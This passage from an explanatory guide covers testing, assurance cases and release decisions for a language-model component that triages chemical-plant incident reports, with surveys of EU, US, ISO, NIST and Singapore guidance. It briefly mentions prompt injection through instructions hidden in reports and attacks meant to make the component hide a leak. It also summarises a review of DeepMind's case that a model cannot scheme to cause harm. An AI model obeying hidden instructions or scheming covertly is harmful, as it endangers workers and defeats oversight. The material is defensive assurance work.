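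- The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. Backup and fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this.
- The system must withstand attackers who try to change its use, outputs or performance. The article's examples include poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model err.

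Prompt injection fits the last description, although Article 15 doesn't use the term. The article sets no maximum failure rate or required number of test items, so the plant's 1% limit would still have to come from its own hazard analysis.

The plant's component may not count as high-risk. For infrastructure, the Act's list of high-risk uses covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical plants in general. It also includes systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for emergency services. A component that did the same job for a gas supplier or an ambulance service could therefore fall under Article 15 even if the plant's doesn't. The plant would need legal advice, because AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as machinery, can also be high-risk.

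Article 15 does not apply yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had entered into force and moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the article's general wording into something engineers can check. Once the European Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The timing is tight. For example, CEN's *Software engineering*, a European draft standard on quality models for AI systems, finished its enquiry stage in March 2026 and has a listed publication date of 18 July 2027, four and a half months before the first deadline. A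 quality model only defines which properties to assess, so engineers would need other standards for how to test those properties and what result is good enough.

Regulators of particular industries add their own documents, and these differ widely in force and scope.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration issued the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. Its recommendations are not legally binding, but they concern the evidence a manufacturer submits when seeking permission to sell a medical device. The guidance covers the finished device, including its user interface, so a good result for the model alone would not be enough.

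The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) covers AI that assists people or works with them. It isn't binding either. It asks for "learning assurance", which means evidence about the training data, the training process and the trained model. A company that rents a general-purpose model could supply little of this evidence, as with the evidence the functional-safety standards ask for.

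The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) binds the department and covers the complete weapon system. It requires testing to show that the system works as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testing only against a fixed list of known attacks is unlikely to meet this requirement.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (TS 42119-2, 2025) applies the general software testing standards of the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series to AI. Under its requirements, AI testing "shall be performed in accordance with ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-2", which defines test processes, and the records must follow 29119-3. ISO and IEC standards are voluntary, so the plant has to meet these requirements only if it claims to follow the standard, or if a contract or regulator demands it.

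### Which documents cover the application

TS 42119-2 covers both the AI system and its parts. It keeps the usual sequence of unit, integration, system and acceptance testing, and adds data quality testing and model testing between the first two. Data quality testing examines the data developers use to produce the model, so a plant that rents its model can't do it. Model testing checks whether the model performs acceptably in its intended context, and the plant can do this with its own incident reports.

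Testers choose tests based on risk, meaning the probability of a harmful event combined with its severity. They identify the risks, rank them, and choose a test or another remedy for each. TS 42119-2 suggests continuous testing for AI systems whose behaviour can change after release, which would suit a hosted model. It also warns that treating one risk can increase another. For instance, making the component more cautious about leaks might cause it to order more unnecessary shutdowns.

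Two further parts of the series would be more useful to the plant, but both are unfinished. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* will give guidance on planning and carrying out red teaming. Part 8, which builds on Part 7, will contain requirements for assessing generative AI systems that receive text and return text, as the plant's component does. In mid-2026, ISO's members still listed both parts as approved work items at stage 20.00, well before publication.

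NIST has drafted narrower, voluntary guidance that deals only with automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a program can score. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the first public draft of this guidance, NIST AI 800-2, released on 30 January 2026. The draft covers language models and AI agents, and its intended readers include organisations that deploy AI, developers and outside evaluators.

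*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that benchmarks suit tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and are less effective for tasks that are subjective, change over time or involve people. The plant could use the NIST draft for its test with 473 serious reports, but not to find out whether supervisors notice a wrong "no action". The draft also recommends writing down what a test measures and how the results will be used, giving a margin of error, and not claiming more than the benchmark can support.

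The plant's engineers have to write their own test, so most of their work lies outside existing benchmarks. In August 2026, NIST released another draft, AI 200-2. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the draft describes a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own evaluations, and the comment period ran until 6 October. NIST AI 800-3, the report on mixed models, adds statistical methods.

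*Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on AI 800-2. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the EU, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The document gives non-binding advice to outside evaluators. It covers automated evaluations that run existing tests on models, and explicitly excludes most of what the plant needs.

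| Outside the document's scope | What it would mean at the plant |
|---|---|
| Building new evaluations | Writing and selecting the incident reports |
| Interpreting results | Deciding what one failure in 473 reports means |
| Testing safeguards and red teaming | Hiding instructions in reports |
| Evaluating agents | Testing a later version that opens work orders |
| Expert assessment of capabilities | Having safety engineers judge the free-text messages |
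| Measuring propensities | Finding out how often the component tends to respond too mildly |
| Human uplift studies | Comparing supervisors with and without the system |

It also excludes the new field of open-world evaluations. The network doesn't consider the excluded topics unimportant. It recommends combining automated evaluations with other kinds and refers readers to other publications on several of these topics.

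Even the advice within scope needs adapting. The network recommends three separate sets of items, so that evaluators don't tune a model's prompts on the items they use for the final score. Two to five items are for first experiments, 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final test. With 300 serious reports, this would leave only 60 to 90 for the final test. By the zero-failure formula, 90 reports with no failures rule out a failure rate above about 3.3%, but the plant needs to rule out one above 1%. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items matters more, so the plant should first reserve the 299 or 473 reports that its criterion requires and develop the component on the rest.

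### Singapore's three steps

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), fits the plant's situation best. The kit is voluntary and focuses on applications that are complete, with their safeguards in place, but not yet in use. IMDA drew on tests of real products by more than 30 companies and on comments from more than 60.

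1. Identify the relevant risks, decide how much testing they need and set the thresholds.
2. Test the application's outputs, then its components.
3. Assess the results against the thresholds and decide what to fix.

The kit covers five risks: hallucination and inaccuracy, bias in decisions, undesirable content, data leakage, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. The plant's main hazard, a response that is too mild, would count as inaccuracy, but that category mainly concerns wrong or invented statements and doesn't distinguish "send a technician" from "no action" in reply to a chlorine leak. The plant would still need its own hazard analysis to decide which errors matter.

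IMDA recommends testing components even when the outputs look good, because a correct output can hide a fault. At the plant, the component might correctly recommend "evacuate" even though the search had returned the record for the wrong pump. Testers can examine a component by itself or remove it and see how the application's behaviour changes. For example, the engineers could run the same reports with and without the guard to see how many errors it stops.

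IMDA leaves each organisation to choose its own pass mark, since a medical diagnosis application needs higher accuracy than one that answers general customer enquiries. The kit suggests testing with at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a broader one, plus more effort on unusual cases where the risk is high. These numbers are enough to find common problems, but 50 prompts without a failure rule out only failure rates above 5.8% at 95% confidence, and 200 rule out only rates above 1.5%.

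For rare failures, the kit contains a misleading figure. A footnote says that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts per kind of risk. With 10,000 independent prompts and a failure rate of 0.01%, however, the chance of seeing at least one failure is only 63%:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

Reaching 99.99% takes about 92,100 prompts, nine times as many. A team that followed the footnote would miss such a failure in more than a third of its tests.

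### Why an audit of the developer is not enough

The plant might hope to rely on checks the model's developer has already passed. Illinois SB 315, for example, concerns audits of companies that develop frontier models (the most capable ones). In Europe, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for valid and reproducible model evaluations.

An auditor who visits the developer sees its models and procedures, but not the plant's instructions, incident records, guard or supervisors. The auditor can't know that the plant's software treats an unreadable reply as "no action". The model the plant receives may also differ from the one the auditor examined. The international network warns that the same model's capabilities can differ materially between providers, for instance because one has compressed it to save memory.

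Under the EU AI Act, a company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model and puts it into service under its own name is the provider of that system and must meet the requirements of Article 15. A good audit of the model is a reason to prefer it over another and can save the plant from repeating tests of general capabilities, but it does not measure how many chlorine leaks the finished system will miss.

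### Wording, order and repeats

Repeat runs receive the most attention of the three kinds of variation. The network tells evaluators to "run multiple trials per item to reduce uncertainty and quantify sampling variation". IMDA wants testers to check that results are "stable across multiple runs under similar conditions", and the NIST draft lists the number of trials per test item among its settings.

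All three mostly treat repetition as a way to improve the measurement. IMDA says that large differences between runs may make the evaluation too unstable to support a firm conclusion. At the plant, such differences would show that the component itself behaves inconsistently. IMDA also allows repeat runs on a representative part of the test set, but the engineers should repeat the test on every serious report, because a representative sample would contain few of them.

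TS 42119-2 calls for "periodic repetition of initial model tests" to check that the model still performs as it did before. This would detect a change in a hosted model, but running each report once a month would reveal little about how much the model's response to that report varies on a single day.

IMDA gives the clearest advice on prompt wording. It says a robust test set includes "differently worded prompts, adversarial phrasing, out-of-distribution queries" and spelling errors. According to the NIST draft, as quoted in Princeton University's comment, prompt format and task conditions may "introduce random or systematic variations". The draft also discusses sensitivity analyses, which measure how much a result changes with such choices.

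The network's evaluators, by contrast, want to know what a model can do, and they learn little about that from a prompt that suits the model badly. They may therefore refine the wording until the model understands the task, as long as they use the tuning set and record each change. The plant's engineers can reword their own instructions in this way, but not the reports.

TS 42119-2 defines 46 terms, including "classification model" and "expert system", but not "prompt" or "language model". Its general clauses leave testers to identify risks, such as a response that changes with a typo, and to choose a test for each.

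None of these passages covers the order of answer options. The omission is most surprising in the network's document, which covers multiple-choice tests and lists temperature, reasoning effort, the provider and the number of trials among the settings to record or justify. In Han's experiment, the same model passed or failed a fixed criterion depending on option order. The plant can still justify an order test under broader clauses, such as the requirement in Article 15 to perform consistently, but an engineer who used any of these documents as a checklist would probably not think to run one.

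### Criticism of the NIST draft

The NIST consultation closed on 31 March 2026, and the network was still citing the January draft in July. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the NIST centre that wrote the draft has since changed its name from CAISI to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST did not plan to publish the comments, so the known criticism comes from organisations that released their own letters and may not represent the other comments.

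Researchers at Princeton object that the draft is mostly about what a model can do and too little about how reliably it does it. They think the draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeat runs to be a basic requirement, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model always fails on the same tasks.

The letter also asks NIST to add the robustness and predictability measures from Rabanser and colleagues' study, including tests with reworded instructions. It asks that reports give the worst outcomes and the range of severity as well as the average. The letter cites aviation as a model for release decisions. Aviation systems must meet reliability targets that depend on the consequences of failure.

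The researchers recommend their own framework and describe their findings as preliminary and based on few benchmarks. Running every task five times also costs five times as much as running it once, which matters for an agent that works for hours on each task. Cost is a weak objection at the plant, where calls are quick and cheap.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil society groups make a more basic criticism in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). NFHA applied the draft to language models that recommend homes to buyers, to see whether the models steered people by race. It concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure. If they leave discrimination out of the objectives, even a well-run evaluation can miss it.

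The groups want explicit tests for discrimination and a stricter tier for uses such as housing, lending, employment and healthcare. In that tier, evaluators would also use human review, red teaming and field tests, and monitoring would continue after release. In NFHA's own trial, people who checked the raw data found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed, which supports the call for human review.

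Industrial safety isn't on the groups' list, but the plant could have the same problem. If the component responded more mildly to reports by Polish staff than to equivalent reports by their colleagues, the Polish staff would face more danger, but the overall failure rate might barely change. The engineers should therefore report results separately for each group of writers whose reports differ in language or style.

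In the letter, the groups also ask for a written plan for replacing any model that an evaluator uses as a judge, because the provider may withdraw the model, which would break the evaluation. They also want NIST to recommend what an organisation should do when a test reveals harm or shows that a system is unfit for its purpose.

Some of this criticism is about topics NIST deliberately left out. In its announcement, NIST accepts that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective and promises guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. Princeton's request for mandatory repeat runs, by contrast, concerns the benchmarks themselves, and it is the more important change for a team that wants to use the draft at a place like the plant.

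### The documents compared

The table compares the general documents. "Not among its examples" means that the passage on variation names other factors but not this one.

| Document | Binding? | Model or application? | Prompt variation | Option order | Repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Application | No, only resilience to errors and inconsistencies | No | No, only consistent performance |
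| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Only by choice, contract or regulation | Both | Not in its general clauses | Not in its general clauses | Periodic repetition of model tests |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | Unfinished | AI systems in general | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Unfinished | Text-based generative AI systems | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| NIST AI 800-2, draft | No | Models and agents | Yes, prompt format | Not among its examples | Yes, as a setting |
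| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | No | Model | Mainly as something to optimise | No | Yes |
| IMDA starter kit | No | Application | Yes, including spelling errors | Not among its examples | Yes |

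## Deciding on release and testing again after changes

The plant's engineers now have mixed results for ordinary reports, altered wordings, attacks and supervisors. To decide whether these results justify release, they can write an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe or secure enough for a stated use.

### An assurance case for the plant

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the component underrates fewer than 1% of serious reports". Evidence is a fact that others can check, such as a test result, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) recommends deductive arguments, in which a larger claim must be true if all the smaller claims supporting it are true.

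A defeater is a specific doubt that would undermine a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) says the team has to refute every defeater or accept it as a remaining risk before the assurance case is finished. The paper also distinguishes what testers measured from what they want to know. At the plant, the engineers measured one failure in 473 serious reports, but they want to know how often the component will fail next year. Statistical methods account for chance, but the prediction also depends on the assumption that real reports resemble the test reports.

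The main claim has to state its scope. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) suggests one that covers the system's whole lifecycle, but only while it operates within a defined scope. The plant's version could be that the system is safe enough to give supervisors their first advice on every incident report. Suppose the tests produced these results:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt | What the plant needs |
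|---|---|---|---|
| The component underrates fewer than 1% of serious reports | One failure in 473 reports | Real reports may be vaguer | A trial on real reports |
| It recommends an unnecessary shutdown for at most 0.02% of reports | None in 5,000 ordinary reports | This rules out only rates above 0.06% | A safeguard: the control room confirms every shutdown |
| Wording and format don't affect its decisions | Quotation marks caused three critical failures, and translation into Polish changed 22 responses | None, because the tests disproved the claim | Code that removes the marks, and a narrower use without Polish reports |
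| An attacker can't make it hide a leak | Two specialists found no working attack in two weeks | Another attacker may find one | A safeguard: the component can't lower an alarm, and supervisors read the original report |
| Supervisors catch four out of five errors | They missed 9 of 50 planted errors, and the limit was 5 | The true share missed could be as high as 29% | A better screen or training, then a new exercise |

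The tests support only the first claim, and the failed exercise with the supervisors weakens even that one. The 1% limit assumed that a fifth of the component's errors would get past other people and detectors. If 29% get past them, the expected number of injuries per year is

20 × p × 0.29 × 1/4 = 1.45p

To keep this at or below one injury per century, p can be at most about 0.7%, so the supervisors' poor result has made the requirement for the language model stricter. A test that allows one failure would then need about 690 serious reports instead of 473.

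### A method for AI systems

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and found three common weaknesses. Many safety cases compared a system with an older one but gave no information about how safe the older one was. Many also left out how independent, recent or repeatable their evidence was. At most a tenth of the studies linked claims to monitoring after release.

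Their method sorts claims by what makes the system safe. A constrained claim, such as "the system is safe for reports in English", holds only within stated limits. A capability-limited claim depends on something the system can't do. For example, the component can't lower an alarm because ordinary code outside the model prevents it. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is weaker support, because a new wording or model version can change it.

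A marginal claim is a claim that the new system is at least as safe as the old one. Lee, Zhu and colleagues illustrate it with a government pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of two people who score tenders. There were no correct scores to compare with, so they measured how often the two reviewers disagreed. On 200 synthetic tenders, two people disagreed in 3.0% of cases, and a person and the model in 2.8%. They conclude that the new arrangement is no worse.

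That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A difference of 0.2 percentage points on 200 tenders is less than one tender, and two reviewers who agree can both be wrong. The 5% limit is also unclear, because the paper sets it for the difference between the two arrangements but then compares it with the 2.8% itself. If the limit applied to the difference, the new arrangement could be inconsistent in almost 8% of cases and still pass. To show that its component was no worse than its supervisors, a plant would need to test both on reports with known correct responses.

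### What an outside review found

A system's developers usually write its safety case, and they have an interest in believing it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines a case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. According to DeepMind, causing such harm would require both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities.

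Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or four person-months in total. They praised DeepMind for publishing a clear argument, but found important gaps:

- The case didn't define "severe harm", or say whether "the model" included tools and memory.
- It applied to internal deployment without saying which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use the model, or for what.
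- It assumed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers cite the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, and a software error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. Neither required any stealth.
- The tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use.

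The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on release or had written it as research. They judged it by the standard for a release decision, which may be stricter than the case's purpose required. Bloomfield also helped develop the review method, so the paper is not neutral evidence that the method works. But anyone can check the missing definitions and the two counterexamples without relying on the method.

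The review also shows that an independent reviewer needs access to the developer and its documents. The team had little contact with DeepMind and no hazard analysis or description of the system, so it spent part of its time reconstructing them. The plant should give an outside reviewer these documents, but only after the reviewer has listed the ways the system could hurt someone. Barrett and colleagues recommend this order so that the developer's list doesn't limit what the reviewer looks for. The reviewer can then write a counter-case arguing against releasing the system.

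### How far behavioural tests can support a case

Bloomfield and Rushby are sceptical of AI assurance in general. In their 2024 paper, they say that random testing, red teaming and robustness checks "deliver very low confidence", because nobody understands in detail how a learned model works. They also name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance. Their *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* says that testing alone isn't enough when very high confidence is required. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) says that tests can refute a claim about an AI system's behaviour but can't prove it.

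Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, distinguish "safe AI" from the safe use of AI. They recommend treating the model as an untrusted part and surrounding it with external checks, instead of trying to make the model itself trustworthy. They expect fine-tuning and better prompts to leave many rare defects in place.

Other researchers rely more on observed behaviour, although they don't reply to Bloomfield and Rushby directly. Lee, Zhu and colleagues accept deductive arguments for controls such as access limits, but argue that such arguments are rarely enough for a model whose abilities people discover only after training. Their method therefore also uses statistics, comparisons and explanations of past failures. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, objects that traditional certification can take years, while some teams release new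 models every week. Bloomfield and Rushby also want frequent updates and more automation, so the disagreement is about how much confidence behavioural tests can provide.

With a limit of 1%, a few hundred realistic reports can give useful confidence, so the plant doesn't have to reject its test results. The warning applies more strongly to the claim about attackers, because no sample represents future attempts. External checks have limits too. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a checker may have to use AI, but say it should be demonstrably more reliable than the system it monitors. The guard in the earlier example, which misses four of the ten reports on which the component fails, would be hard to justify by that standard.

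### Four possible decisions

| Decision | When it is appropriate | At the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The evidence supports every claim for the intended use | The system advises on all reports |
| Release with limits | A tested safeguard or a narrower use deals with every unsupported claim | It advises on English reports, and the control room confirms shutdowns |
| Trial alongside the existing process | The tests leave a question that real use can answer safely | Supervisors work as before, and only the engineers see the responses |
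| Refuse | The tests disprove an essential claim and no safeguard is adequate | The project ends or returns to development |

Given the results above, the plant should choose the trial. Its supervisors miss too many errors for a release with limits. While the screen is being redesigned, the trial can show whether real reports resemble the test reports. It can't replace the main test, because the plant would receive only about ten serious reports in six months, and even ten correct responses would rule out only failure rates above 26%.

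*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes rules for such decisions, including that an unresolved claim never counts as safe and that limiting use is not a sufficient safeguard against severe harm. Letting the component handle only a tenth of reports would reduce the expected number of injuries, but wouldn't protect the people named in those reports. A restricted release therefore needs a tested control, outside the model, that stops the harm from reaching anyone.

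Srivastava also wants the person who authorises a high-risk system to be separate from both the evaluators and the business owner. At the plant, this could be the site manager, unless they also run the project. The safety engineers would state which claims the evidence supports, and the manager would accept or reject the remaining risk by name, with an expiry date. If the risk exceeds the manager's authority, the company's board would decide. Nobody has tested whether these rules improve decisions, and Srivastava warns that a record can satisfy all of them and still describe an unsafe system.

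### What the record must contain

Someone who investigates an accident two years later should be able to reconstruct what the plant tested and why it released the system. The record therefore needs:

- the exact model version, the provider, and every setting, including the limit on output length
- the full instructions, the order of the responses, and the versions of the guard, the search software and the surrounding code
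- the test reports, their right responses and the rules for scoring them
- every attempt, every failure and every unreadable reply, with the original output
- every excluded report, with the reason and the name of the person who excluded it
- the decision, its conditions, the person who made it and the date it expires.

The engineers should decide which reports are unclear before they run the test, because excluding reports afterwards can hide failures. Suppose they started with 477 serious reports, removed four as "unclear" after seeing the responses, and found one failure in the remaining 473. If the component had also failed on three of the four removed reports, the true result would be four failures in 477.

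Zhao's prototype links each test result to the tested file with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Software then compares the results with a written policy and blocks any release that doesn't comply. The plant could do this for its instructions, code and test reports, but not for a rented model, because it never receives the model file and has to trust the provider's version name.

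An automatic gate can also apply a bad rule consistently. In one of Zhao's examples, one model withstands 80% of attacks and another withstands 60%, and the rule gives their combination the lower figure. But if the combination withstands an attack only when both models do, it could withstand as few as 40%.

### Changes that require new tests

The plant can list in advance which changes require which tests:

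| Change | Example | Minimum response |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A new version or a different provider | Repeat all tests of the component and the system |
| Prompt | A new sentence about ammonia | Repeat the main test with new reports, then the wording, order and attack tests |
| Data source | The search now includes reports from another site | Test the system with missing, wrong and malicious records |
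| Tool | The component can now open work orders | Carry out a new hazard analysis before any testing |
| Users | Contractors start submitting reports | Collect examples of their reports and test those separately |
| Silent change by the provider | Responses shift although the version name stays the same | Return to the old process until the engineers know what changed |

Srivastava suggests a more graduated system, in which each piece of evidence lists the parts it depends on. A major change to a critical part invalidates the evidence, a minor one requires a retest, and a trivial one requires a review. This would save work on evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as a test of the code that removes quotation marks. But it is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody can tell from the size of a change how much it will affect the responses. Srivastava's rules also don't account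 for the combined effect of many small changes. The plant's criterion is safer for serious reports, since any change to the model, instructions or settings invalidates the result.

That criterion also requires new reports for every attempt, and the plant collects only 20 serious ones a year. Its management could allow one exception. If the provider withdraws a model, the engineers could reuse the old reports to test its replacement, provided nobody has used those reports to adjust the instructions. The engineers would have to name the replacement before the test, so that they can't try several models and keep the best.

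Some changes happen without anyone at the site deciding on them. In Med Device Online's *CSV Assumes The AI System Sits Still — It Doesn't* (2026), the consultant Sachin Bhandari recalls an AI system whose validation documents were complete and signed. Its model had been retrained twice since approval, with no change request and no error in any log. This is a single anecdote, but it shows why the version in the approval document has to match the one in use.

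Version pinning means requesting one exact model version instead of a general name that always points to the latest one. This prevents planned upgrades from reaching the plant unannounced. The provider can still change the hardware or software that runs the model, and will eventually withdraw the pinned version.

To detect silent changes, the engineers can send the same 200 reports every night, which takes ten minutes at three seconds per call. In the wording tests, rerunning unchanged reports altered 0.6% of responses, so about one altered response a night should be expected even without an update. An alarm set at six or more altered responses would go off by chance less than once a year. An update that altered 5% of responses would trigger it on the first night about 94% of the time.

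### Why equal totals can hide new failures

Suppose the plant runs 1,000 reports through the old and the new version of the component. Each version fails on 12, so both have a failure rate of 1.2%. Comparing them report by report gives a different picture:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 980 | 8 |
| Old version fails | 8 | 4 |

Only four failures occur in both versions. The new version corrects eight old failures and adds eight new ones. As with reordered options, the new failures could be more dangerous than the ones they replace.

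New failures also matter because people have adapted to the old ones. The engineers may have added a rule to the guard for each of the 12 reports, and supervisors may have learned which kinds of report to distrust. If those measures caught all 12 old failures but none of the new ones, failures reaching the plant floor would rise from zero to eight.

Regression tests should therefore compare individual items. Some of the eight new failures may come from run-to-run variation, so the engineers should run both versions several times. If a second run of the old version typically produces two new failures, the change of version probably caused about six of the eight. An engineer should read all eight, and a single new critical failure should stop the release until the engineers have explained it.

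A significance test is too weak to rule out degradation after an update. In their pattern for updates, Lee, Zhu and colleagues call for "no statistically significant degradation" compared with the previous version. If the new version corrected eight failures but added 16, total failures would rise by two thirds, from 12 to 20, yet the increase would not be significant under McNemar's test (p = 0.15).

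### Staged rollout and monitoring

After a successful trial, the plant can introduce the system in stages, starting with one production unit on the day shift, when more engineers are present. Before each stage, the engineers should check that they can switch back to the previous version or to the old process within minutes. A stage can reveal slow replies, confusing screens and unexpected reports, but it gives little evidence about rare failures, because a unit that produces a fifth of the plant's reports would produce only one serious report in three months.

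Counting accidents is equally uninformative after full release. At the 1% limit, the component would underrate one serious report every five years. If its failure rate rose to 5%, it would underrate one a year, and the plant could easily go a year without noticing. Bhandari warns that a model can get worse without any error message or downtime. He recommends tracking changes in the inputs, checking a sample of real outputs against known answers, and recording how often people override the system and in which direction.

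The nightly set at the plant uses the same reports each time, so it can reveal a change in the model but not in how staff write. The engineers also need to track the length, language and subject of incoming reports, and how often the system gives each response. For every "no action" and "send a technician", they should record what people later found on site. If supervisors override the advice less often, it may have improved, or they may have stopped checking it. A new exercise with planted errors can show which explanation is right.

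The monitoring needs testing as well. Srivastava recommends making the monitor fail during tests of the safeguards. The plant could feed altered responses into a copy of the monitoring system and check that the alarm reaches a named person with the authority to switch the component off.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise some changes to an AI-enabled medical device before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device passes the agreed tests after each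 change.

The plant could use the same approach internally. For example, the site manager could agree in advance that engineers may add new pump names to the instructions, as long as the component passes the full set of tests and produces no new critical failure. The engineers could then release the change without waiting for a new decision.

The approach works less well for a new model from the provider, because nobody can describe its behaviour in advance. The plant can agree beforehand on the tests that any replacement has to pass, but the site manager should still make a new decision after seeing the results. If the provider withdraws the old version before the replacement has passed, supervisors go back to reading every report themselves, so the plant has to keep them in practice.
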